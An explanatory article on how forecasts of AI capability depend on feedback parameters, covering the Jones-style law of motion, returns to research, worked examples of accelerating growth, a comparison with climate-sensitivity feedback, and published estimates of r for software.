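# How forecasts of AI capability depend on uncertain feedback effects

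## What is a feedback parameter in a forecast of AI progress?

A feedback parameter is a number in a growth model that sets how strongly progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up further AI progress. Forecasters need such numbers because AI systems now do part of the work of AI development, such as writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data. If this help stays weak, AI will keep improving at roughly the pace that human researchers and new chips allow. If it becomes strong enough, each improvement will bring the next one sooner, and a forecast that omits this effect could be badly wrong.

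Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, write in a METR research note that they want to forecast how capable AI systems will be. To do this, they need to know whether the rapid growth of the past five years will accelerate.

### From a trend line to a model with feedback

The simplest forecast extends a past trend, such as growth in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute (the amount of calculation) that developers need to reach a fixed level of AI capability. A new training method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles A. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means A grew by a factor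 of about 2.5 a year. Extending this trend implies that A will rise about another fortyfold in four years.

A trend line of this kind doesn't account for what produced the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3 times a year. The steady trend in A may only reflect steady growth in these inputs. A feedback model makes the rate of progress depend on the inputs, and it includes AI as one of them. The two methods give similar forecasts while people do nearly all the research, but different forecasts once AI does a large share of it.

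Research effort, R, is the combined input to AI research from human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. If the elasticity of discoveries to the number of researchers is 0.5, one per cent more researchers make about half a per cent more discoveries, and twice as many make 41 per cent more.

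### The law of motion

The equation at the centre of these models comes from the economics of growth. Earlier theories implied that a larger research workforce would raise an economy's growth rate. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model to fit the record. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, later asked what AI would do to growth, and whether it could bring about a "singularity". For AI research, with A as algorithmic efficiency, the standard law of motion is:

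dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new efficiency that researchers find per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to think about:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time doubles the growth rate. At a lower λ, the growth rate rises by less because some of the researchers pursue the same ideas.

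The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a research staff of constant size could improve A by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate from a given research effort.

β varies widely between fields. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) estimates it at about 3 for the United States economy as a whole, taking λ as 1, because productivity growth held steady or declined while the number of researchers rose many times over. For Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, he estimates about 0.2. Even with a β that small, doubling chip density took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period Jones examines as it had in the early 1970s.

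The reason ideas get harder to find also matters, since an AI researcher might not face the same obstacles as a human one. Aghion and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that people must learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI that can take in far more of the literature might largely escape this. The other is fishing out, in which researchers find the easy ideas first, and a more capable researcher does not replenish them. So a β that economists measured on human researchers could be too high for AI, but isn't necessarily.

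Most of the argument depends on the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate. With λ at 1, Jones's figures imply an r of about one third for the American economy and about 5 for chip density.

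Growth in chip density never accelerated, despite its high r, because people did the research and their number did not rise in proportion to chip density. A high r produces acceleration only when the research output supplies more researchers.

### When AI does the research

Now let AI do all the research labour while the stock of compute stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. (Strictly, the number of copies depends on the compute that it takes to run a model and not to train it, but the two kinds of efficiency have probably improved at similar rates.) Putting A in the place of R gives:

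(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate increases if λ is larger than β (r = λ/β > 1) and decreases if λ is smaller (r < 1).

| Returns to research | Research effort for each doubling of A, against the last | Time for each doubling | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | More than twice as much | Longer than the last | Slows down |
| r equal to 1 | Exactly twice as much | Same as the last | Steady exponential growth |
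| r above 1 | Less than twice as much | Shorter than the last | Accelerates |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before it, so the whole infinite series of doublings fits into eight months.

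The tripling case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the other to about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both.

Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, yet AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The value of r for AI research is uncertain. Forethought collects estimates for various kinds of software, and some are below 1 while others are above it.

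The assumption that R rises in step with A holds only after full automation, and perhaps not even then. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with two further elasticities: how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities, and how much a gain in capabilities raises research effort. Elasticities multiply along a loop, so progress in A accelerates if r times these two numbers exceeds 1. Where people still do most of the work, a better AI model adds little to total effort, so the product can be below 1 even when r is high. They consider the link from capabilities to research effort the hardest to measure.

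### The software, hardware and investment loops

The loop described so far is the software loop, in which better AI does more AI research and so improves AI software, with compute held fixed. Each cycle could be quick because nothing has to be manufactured.

In the hardware loop, better AI improves chip design or production, which supplies more compute for AI. This loop is likely to be slower because it depends on physical processes.

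In the investment loop, better AI raises revenue or output, which pays for more compute and research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate within a single AI company, which spends its income on more chips, as well as across a whole economy.

In reality, the feedback loops operate at the same time. Forethought holds hardware fixed to find out whether software alone could sustain an acceleration, but says that hardware is unlikely to stay fixed.

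### Automation, acceleration and infinity

People often confuse three claims. The first is that AI can do all of AI research. The second is that AI progress can accelerate on its own, meaning that its growth rate rises without any growth in outside inputs such as compute or human researchers. The third is that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion.

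Even when AI systems do all the research, each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1. Growth can also explode without full automation. Aghion and colleagues give a case in which AI does only half the tasks in research and half the tasks in goods production, and growth still explodes for some values of the other parameters. (In an annotated copy of the chapter, Jones points out a faulty step in the published proof and credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct one.) This result depends on the assumption that abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work. If every task is essential and machines cannot make up for the missing people, the tasks left to humans limit growth.

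Growth can accelerate without ever reaching infinity. Aghion and colleagues separate a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a definite date. Automating all production of goods while technology keeps improving causes the first type, and automating all production of ideas can cause the second. In the simple law of motion with constant λ and β, any r above 1 leads to infinity by a definite date, which may be one reason people treat acceleration and explosion as the same thing.

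No real quantity reaches infinity. A real acceleration can end after a few doublings, because λ and β may not stay constant. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, so researchers can at most double its efficiency.

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the best-known version of the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). These steps establish that AI could take over the research,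 but Good's conclusion also requires that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. In terms of the law of motion, his conclusion follows if r is above 1 and fails if r is below 1, and he gives no reason in the passage to believe either.

Later terms have not made the discussion clearer. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very rapid, accelerating progress that ends in AI far beyond human ability, but growth need not become infinite. "Recursive self-improvement" is more ambiguous. According to the METR note, some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to growth faster than exponential, and some only to research that runs without humans. People who agree on every fact about AI research can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

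### Numbers, equations and choices

A forecaster who uses the law of motion can be wrong in several ways, and more data helps with only some of them. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the numbers in a given model, such as λ and β. Better records of research effort and algorithmic efficiency would reduce it.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations are right. The derivation above assumed that R rises with A and that the fixed supply of compute for experiments doesn't limit progress. If AI researchers need more and more experiments to make progress, that assumption is wrong, and a precise estimate of r from the old equation won't fix the forecast.

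Progress also depends on what people decide to do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that politics and regulation could slow deployment a good deal even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold. Research alone seems very unlikely to produce an r of exactly 1, but Forethought describes how governments and companies might keep progress near that path by adding restrictions when it seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as many countries did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters could not predict this by measuring λ or β.

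It therefore helps to distinguish projections from forecasts. A projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as "If r is 1.5, AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, each doubling of A will take about 79 per cent as long as the last". A forecast also says how likely the outcome is, so it needs a probability that r is near 1.5, that the equation holds, and that nobody intervenes. Forethought's analysis is mostly a projection, since it describes what happens "by default", with AI companies pursuing their own short-term interests. The analysis says it was written partly in the hope that people would change course. If they do, the projection will not come true, but that will not show it was mistaken.

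## Why do small differences in feedback strength change the forecast so much?

Errors in estimating feedback strength compound over time. If each gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate by slightly more than a forecaster assumed, the next gain comes sooner and raises the growth rate again, which brings forward the gain after it. The error is small after one year, but after five it can change the forecast more than tenfold. When AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, the law of motion has an exact solution, so readers can check this with a calculator.

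### Solving the fully automated case

In this case the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Let p stand for λ − β, and let g0 be the growth rate at the start, when efficiency is A0. The growth rate at any later time is:

g = g0 · (A/A0)^p

When A rises by one per cent, g changes by about p per cent. Because r = λ/β, p also equals β(r − 1), so it is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1.

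To get from here to a forecast, we need to know how g changes over time. A grows at the rate g, and g itself grows at p times that rate, which means that 1/g falls by p every year:

1/g = 1/g0 − p·t

The time efficiency takes to double is 0.69 times 1/g, so it changes by the same amount every year. It shrinks until it reaches zero if p is positive, and lengthens if p is negative.

Solving for g gives g = g0/(1 − p·g0·t). Adding up this growth rate over time gives the logarithm of A, and hence A itself:

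A(t) = A0 · (1 − p·g0·t)^(−1/p)

As p approaches zero, the formula turns into ordinary exponential growth, A0·e^(g0·t). If p is negative, the bracket gets larger with time, and A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is positive, the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero at the time

t* = 1/(p·g0)

At that point A is infinite.

The same derivation applies beyond AI software. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for the capital that pays for compute, assuming that capital's rate of increase is proportional to capital raised to a power greater than 1.

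### Direction, pace and timing

The returns to research, r, determine whether growth accelerates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each extra one per cent of cumulative research, after subtracting duplicated effort, changes the growth rate by r − 1 per cent. The growth rate therefore rises by 0.2 per cent if r is 1.2 and falls by 0.2 per cent if r is 0.8.

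But r alone doesn't determine how quickly any of this happens, which also depends on β and g0. Suppose r is 1.5 and efficiency initially triples each year. If β is 0.2, then λ is 0.3, p is 0.1 and the formula diverges after about nine years. If β is 0.6, then λ is 0.9, p is 0.3 and it diverges after about three years. In the slower case, ideas become harder to find more gradually, but the extra AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, so each doubling of A adds much less to the growth rate.

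Doubling the starting growth rate, g0, halves the time until each event in the forecast. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of recent growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scales, to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. At p = 0.1, divergence is about 11 years away using the lower estimate and about 4 years away using the higher one. However, g0 is the growth rate when AI takes over the research, which could be well above today's if the takeover suddenly increases research effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, so a developer with more chips at the time of the takeover would start with a higher g0.

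(Readers who compare sources should check what r means in each. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* it stands for 1 + λ − β, which is 1 + p here. Acceleration still begins at 1, but the numbers differ: with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 2 and this other r is 1.5.)

A small percentage error in λ or β can also be a large percentage error in p, because p is the difference between the two and they may be close together. For example, if λ is estimated at 0.6 and β at 0.5, p is 0.1. If the true λ is ten per cent higher, p is 0.16, and if it is ten per cent lower, p is 0.04. If the starting pace is tripling each year in both cases, divergence comes after about 6 years with the higher λ and about 23 years with the lower.

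### A worked example

Suppose efficiency initially triples each year, so g0 is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The table shows the growth in A for four values of p.

| p | Time for each doubling, against the last | Growth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Formula diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 2.8-fold | 17-fold | 80-fold | Never |
| 0 | The same | 3-fold | 27-fold | 243-fold | Never |
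| +0.1 | 7% shorter | 3.2-fold | 55-fold | About 2,900-fold | 9.1 years |
| +0.2 | 13% shorter | 3.5-fold | 217-fold | No value | 4.55 years |

The five-year figures come from setting g0 to about 1.1 and t to 5. When p is 0.1, p·g0·t is 0.549, so the bracket is 0.451, and raising it to the power of −10 gives about 2,900. When p is −0.1, the bracket is 1.549, and raising it to the power of 10 gives about 80.

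If λ is 1, values of p from −0.1 to +0.1 correspond to values of r from 0.91 to 1.11. That range is narrow for a quantity whose published estimates fall on both sides of 1, but growth is 80-fold at one end and 2,900-fold at the other. The cases would be hard to tell apart after the first year, when growth would be 2.8-fold, 3-fold or 3.2-fold, because researchers disagree about whether the present figure is nearer to three or ten.

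The range is also lopsided. Lowering p from 0 to −0.1 cuts five-year growth by a factor of three, while raising it to +0.1 multiplies growth by 12. Expanding the formula for small p explains why:

ln(A/A0) ≈ g0·t + p·(g0·t)²/2 + p²·(g0·t)³/3

The first term is the exponential trend. The second contains the main effect of p and grows with the square of time, so a forecast twice as far ahead is about four times as sensitive to an error in p (on the logarithmic scale). The third term is positive whether p is positive or negative, so it reduces any slowdown and adds to any acceleration.

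In a five-year forecast, the distance of p from zero matters far more than its sign. Efficiency grows 210-fold over the five years at p = −0.01 and 284-fold at p = +0.01. The formula diverges at p = +0.01, but only after 91 years. Even at p = −0.1, efficiency is still doubling every year at the end of the fifth year.

### What the infinity means

A cannot become infinite, because developers would then need no compute to reach a given level of capability. Under the formula with p = 0.2, efficiency is doubling every week by about seven weeks before the date of divergence, when A is already nearly 40 million times its starting value. Real progress would depart from the formula before then, because experiments take time to run and there is a limit to how much compute a method wastes at the start.

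Authors who use this equation generally accept that progress cannot really become infinite in finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes earlier work on the software loop as treating infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. It also mentions a forecast of world population that followed the same kind of curve. That forecast had the population becoming infinite on a date only a month after the paper was written, and there was no sign of this happening.

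The infinity comes partly from assuming that p is constant. Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite, among the possible effects of AI. No constant p can produce one. Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities vary and expect AI progress to come in temporary spurts.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the model is "something of a lower bound" because it describes a growing number of AI workers with the same abilities, whereas real AI systems could also do research that made them more intelligent. But the equation also leaves out shortages of experimental compute and human judgement, which would slow progress. The model is therefore a lower bound only if those shortages matter less than the gains in intelligence.

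### The same problem in climate science

Climate scientists use a formula with a similar weakness to estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) set out to explain why the range of estimates had barely narrowed in 30 years and why it always had a long tail of very high values.

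Without feedback, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2 °C. But warming changes the amount of water vapour, cloud and ice, and those changes affect the temperature in turn. If they supply a fraction f of the total warming, the total equals 1.2 °C plus f times the total, and therefore:

warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker illustrate this with a mean of 0.65 for f and a standard deviation of 0.13, which are typical of studies of climate models. At the mean, the warming is 3.4 °C. Lowering f by one standard deviation, to 0.52, reduces the warming by 0.9 °C, to 2.5 °C, but raising f by the same amount, to 0.78, increases it by about 2 °C, to 5.5 °C. Within two standard deviations of the mean, the warming ranges from about 2 °C to about 13 °C.

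Small differences in f matter so much because the formula gets steeper as f approaches 1. A small error in f changes the ratio of total warming to no-feedback warming by the error times the square of that ratio. When feedbacks triple the warming, the ratio changes by about nine times the error in f.

An error of a given size has the same effect whichever feedback it comes from, because the individual values of f add up. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker cite, water vapour and the related change of temperature with height contribute 0.42 to f, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Clouds contribute only 0.17, but with a standard deviation of 0.11, so they add more to the uncertainty. Similarly, in the AI equation, an error of 0.1 in λ changes p by the same amount as an error of 0.1 in β.

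Roe and Baker expected that better knowledge of the individual processes would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, welcomed their explanation but pointed out that papers from the 1980s already contained essentially the same result. It also rejected the idea that climate sensitivity is unknowable, because evidence about past climates constrains the warming directly, without requiring an estimate of f.

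### The dispute over the linear formula

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, objected that the long tail comes from a mathematical shortcut. The formula assumes that f stays the same however much the planet warms. In general it won't, and the simplest correction adds a term in the square of the warming, W:

4 = (1 − f)·W/0.3 + c·W²

The 4 is roughly the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, and 0.3 is the warming without feedback, in °C per watt per square metre. If c is zero, this is the formula above. As f approaches 1, the first term on the right approaches zero, so the squared term can no longer be ignored. With a positive c, the warming at f = 1 is the square root of 4/c, which is finite. Zaliapin and Ghil found that the lopsidedness also decreases quickly as c increases.

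Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepted the algebra but denied that it applied. They collected values of c from published studies of climate models and found that these typically lie between −0.06 and 0.06. They estimated that a positive c would have to be almost ten times larger than this to make much difference to the tail. Zaliapin and Ghil had illustrated their argument with values of 0.1, 1 and 10.

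Putting different values of c into the equation shows what the argument was about.

| Value of c | Warming at f = 0.52 | At f = 0.65 | At f = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original formula) | 2.5 °C | 3.4 °C | 5.5 °C |
| +0.06 (top of the models' range) | 2.3 °C | 3.0 °C | 4.1 °C |
| −0.06 (bottom of the models' range) | 2.8 °C | 4.4 °C | No stable level |
| +1 (an illustration from Zaliapin and Ghil) | 1.4 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C |

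At c = 1 the lopsidedness has nearly gone, as Zaliapin and Ghil claimed. At 0.06 it is weaker but still plain. At −0.06 it is worse than in the original formula, because the feedback gets stronger as the planet warms. (Roe and Baker adjust f for each value of c so that every curve passes through the same central estimate. This changes the individual figures, but the tail survives at c = 0.06.)

Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) acknowledged in *Reply to Roe and Baker’s comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity”* that Roe and Baker had openly applied one linear relationship with an uncertain slope, which removed their main concern. They still held that the slope would not stay constant over a wide range of temperatures, and that Roe and Baker had left out part of c when they calculated it. They also objected that the lopsided result needs a broad and symmetric spread of errors in f, which nobody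 had given a physical reason to expect. If the spread were narrow, or had its own tail towards low values, the long tail in warming would not follow.

Later work supports Zaliapin and Ghil's view that the linear formula has limits, but in most models correcting it makes high warming more likely. Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015), in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, agreed that the formula fails in the high tail. They found that if feedback strengthens with warming, studies that assume a constant f probably underestimate the risk of extreme warming. In one of their cases, the first doubling of carbon dioxide causes an unremarkable 3.4 °C of warming, but after the second doubling their equation has no stable temperature. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback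 temperature dependence*, reported that each further doubling causes more warming than the last in 13 of 14 climate models.

The dispute is a reason not to assume that a more realistic equation will forecast slower AI progress. Ceilings and bottlenecks would lower p as progress continues, much as a positive c lowers the warming. But p could also rise for a time, for instance if better AI duplicated less of its own work.

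### How far the comparison goes

Both formulas have a bracket that can shrink to zero, 1 − f in the climate formula and 1 − p·g0·t in the AI formula. The climate bracket does not contain time, and warming eventually settles at a finite level for every f below 1, such as 3.4 °C when f is 0.65. Because the AI bracket includes time, any positive p eventually brings it to zero. Even when p is negative, efficiency never settles at a final level. The AI equation describes a growth rate, so a forecast from it must specify a date.

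Climate scientists also have a reason to rule out values beyond the threshold. The climate was stable before industrialisation, and the blog post *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), which discusses Zaliapin and Ghil's paper, notes that this would have been impossible with f above 1. This argument doesn't work for AI research, which has never been stable. People have also done most of the research so far, so its past growth doesn't show what would happen once AI supplied the labour. p could therefore be positive or negative.

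The long tails also differ. In climate science, the long tail is toward high warming. In the AI equation, the long tail for growth by a given date is toward very high values, but for the date of divergence it is toward late dates. If efficiency triples each year at the start, growth diverges in about 6 years at p = 0.15, 9 years at p = 0.10 and 18 years at p = 0.05, and it never diverges at p = 0. The same symmetric uncertainty about p therefore makes the date seem open-ended and five-year growth seem explosive.

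Suppose a forecaster's belief about p is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The median forecast for growth over five years is 243-fold, with about a two-in-three chance that growth lies between 80-fold and 2,900-fold. There is also about a 3 per cent chance that p is above 0.18, in which case the formula diverges before the five years are up. Those cases alone make the average forecast infinite.

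Deleting every run that diverges would bias an AI forecast against fast growth, because those runs have the strongest feedback. The very fast growth in such a run may be realistic, even though the infinite value that follows is not. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues suspect that similar practices have biased climate models against runaway behaviour. They describe a set of climate simulations in which 20 per cent of the parameter choices gave a model that had not regained stability 70 years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, and the researchers who ran the simulations disregarded those cases.

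## How strong is the feedback through software research, and how well is it measured?

Published central estimates of the returns to research, r, range from about 0.8 to 4 for different kinds of software. Most of the intervals around them include 1, the threshold for acceleration. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, and both are hard to measure. The estimates use data from years when people did nearly all the research.

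### Estimating r from growth rates

Write g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. Taking logarithms of the law of motion and differentiating with respect to time gives:

growth rate of g_A = λ·g_R − β·g_A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero, and therefore:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Both rates are continuous, so each is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6.

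The formula needs only two trends, so it works even when the data are too poor to separate λ from β, as they often are. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that some earlier estimates put λ above 1. This would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which they consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still usable.

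The formula also assumes that growth rates have settled. When research effort suddenly starts to grow faster, efficiency growth catches up slowly, so g_A/g_R is at first lower than the true r. If β is 0.2 and efficiency will eventually triple each year, closing two thirds of the gap takes roughly five years. This is a problem for estimates that use data from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown very fast since then.

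Finally, R has to include every input that grew. If it omits a fast-growing one, g_R is too low and r is too high.

### The main estimates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare several ways to estimate r in *Estimating Idea Production*. They consider the simple ratio rough, and recommend fitting a model with random fluctuations when there is a long record, or adding prior assumptions when there is little data. One of their case studies is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose frequent updates between 2013 and 2024 let researchers trace how much compute successive versions needed to play at a given strength. Efficiency mostly rose in small steps, with a jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. The estimate of r for computer chess is about 0.83.

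AI research has no record this good. For image recognition, Forethought cites an Epoch AI analysis that measures effort by the number of researchers and finds a median r of 1.4. Ho and Whitfill instead count published papers, for both computer vision and language models. They have only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field, so they combine it with weak prior assumptions, using the Bayesian method from Erdil and colleagues.

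Forethought also gives an overall range for AI software, based partly on judgement. Besides its estimates for chess and image recognition, it gives central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It adds a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, based on their efficiency typically improving by 28 per cent a year while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent.

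The overall range also accounts for gains that training efficiency doesn't measure. Suppose a developer uses a doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable model, and the new model is worth as much to research as four copies of the old one. One doubling of efficiency has then produced two doublings of research labour, so the effective r is twice the measured r. Forethought thinks new capabilities could plausibly double r, and improvements made after the main training stage could raise it by up to another factor of two. Its best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4, or about 0.5 to 2 if compute stops growing.

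The table uses figures for Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and an interval for the chess estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Source | Software | Data and method | r | Interval | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Stockfish versions, 2013–2024; statistical fit | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Yes |
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Image recognition | Efficiency trend, 2012–2022; number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) | Yes |
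| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Average efficiency trend; number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Average efficiency trend; number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | No |
| Forethought | AI software overall | Judgement from several fields | None given | 1–4 | At the lower end |
| Forethought | AI software with compute fixed | Judgement | None given | 0.5–2 | Yes |

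Three of the four statistical intervals include 1. The interval for language models, the most relevant kind of software here, excludes 1. That doesn't settle the question, because the count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which owe a great deal to work on computer vision. The two vision estimates also aren't fully independent, since both come from Epoch AI and use much the same approach. Chess has the best data and the lowest r, but it is the least similar to building language models.

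The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its measure of research effort were correct. Erdil and colleagues propose a basic test for such a measure: a model that uses it should predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They report that often no available measure passes.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the performance of models that differ in size, data and design, so their estimates depend on their statistical assumptions.

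The best-known estimate for language models is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. If research effort grew 2.3-fold a year, as staff numbers at OpenAI did, this interval alone would be consistent with any r between 0.7 and 2.2.

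Even for one task, studies can disagree enough to change the estimate of r substantially. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Epoch AI estimates that it doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the slower rate applied to the whole period, the simple ratio would put r for image recognition near 0.8 instead of 1.4.

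The 2.7-fold estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with further training, better prompts and supporting software. An analysis that Forethought cites found that one such innovation often improves performance on a particular kind of task more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. This helps explain why published estimates for the whole process of building a model go as high as tenfold a year. An estimate of r based on the tenfold figure should count everyone who contributes, including the people who prepare data and test prompts.

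For the software loop, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes its main estimate from *The price of progress* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimate that better algorithms cut this price 3.2-fold each year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The data cover about a year and a half and a small set of models that anyone can download.

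Unadjusted prices have fallen much faster, 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Part of this decline comes from cheaper chips and changes in pricing. Developers also spend extra compute on training to get a model that needs less compute to run. Cutting the running compute tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing it.

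### Gains that depend on scale

A study by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), raises a more serious problem for estimates of r. They retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the results to the amounts of compute that leading developers use. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contribute a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that is independent of scale, or about 9 per cent a year.

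The gain from a new design can depend on scale. For example, a design might be no better than the old one for small models but need only a tenth of the compute for models 10,000 times as large. Its advantage would then grow as the fourth root of compute. Training compute for the leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so the advantage would rise by about 46 per cent a year after the design's discovery, without any further research. A study that looked only at the leading models would count this rise as continuing algorithmic progress and attribute it to the researchers.

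With compute fixed, this automatic growth would stop. If only the scale-independent gains continued, at 9 per cent a year, and research effort grew as fast as OpenAI's staff, r would be about 0.1, far too low for the software loop to sustain an acceleration.

However, this value is probably too low. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still discover designs that work best at large scale, and they would get the full benefit at their current scale. That benefit would be large if they already had a lot of compute, but it would not keep growing. Rising compute also can't easily explain the 700-fold gain since 2019 that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2, a small model by current standards. The two findings cover different periods, though, so both may be right.

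Forethought describes another way growing compute may have helped past research. Each time researchers gained access to much more hardware, they could look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. If the hardware stays the same, they will use up the easy ideas for that scale and progress will become harder more quickly, so β in the law of motion would be higher than the historical data suggest.

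On the other hand, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Developers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. This works less well if the value of an idea changes with scale, because an experiment at one small size would miss the best ideas. Researchers would have to test each idea at several sizes and work out the trend.

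### Counting staff and compute

The usual measure of research effort is the number of people. Ho and Whitfill find that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from late 2022, a continuous rate of about 0.85. They use a rate of 1.1 for efficiency growth, or a tripling each year. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3, which suggests the software loop could accelerate.

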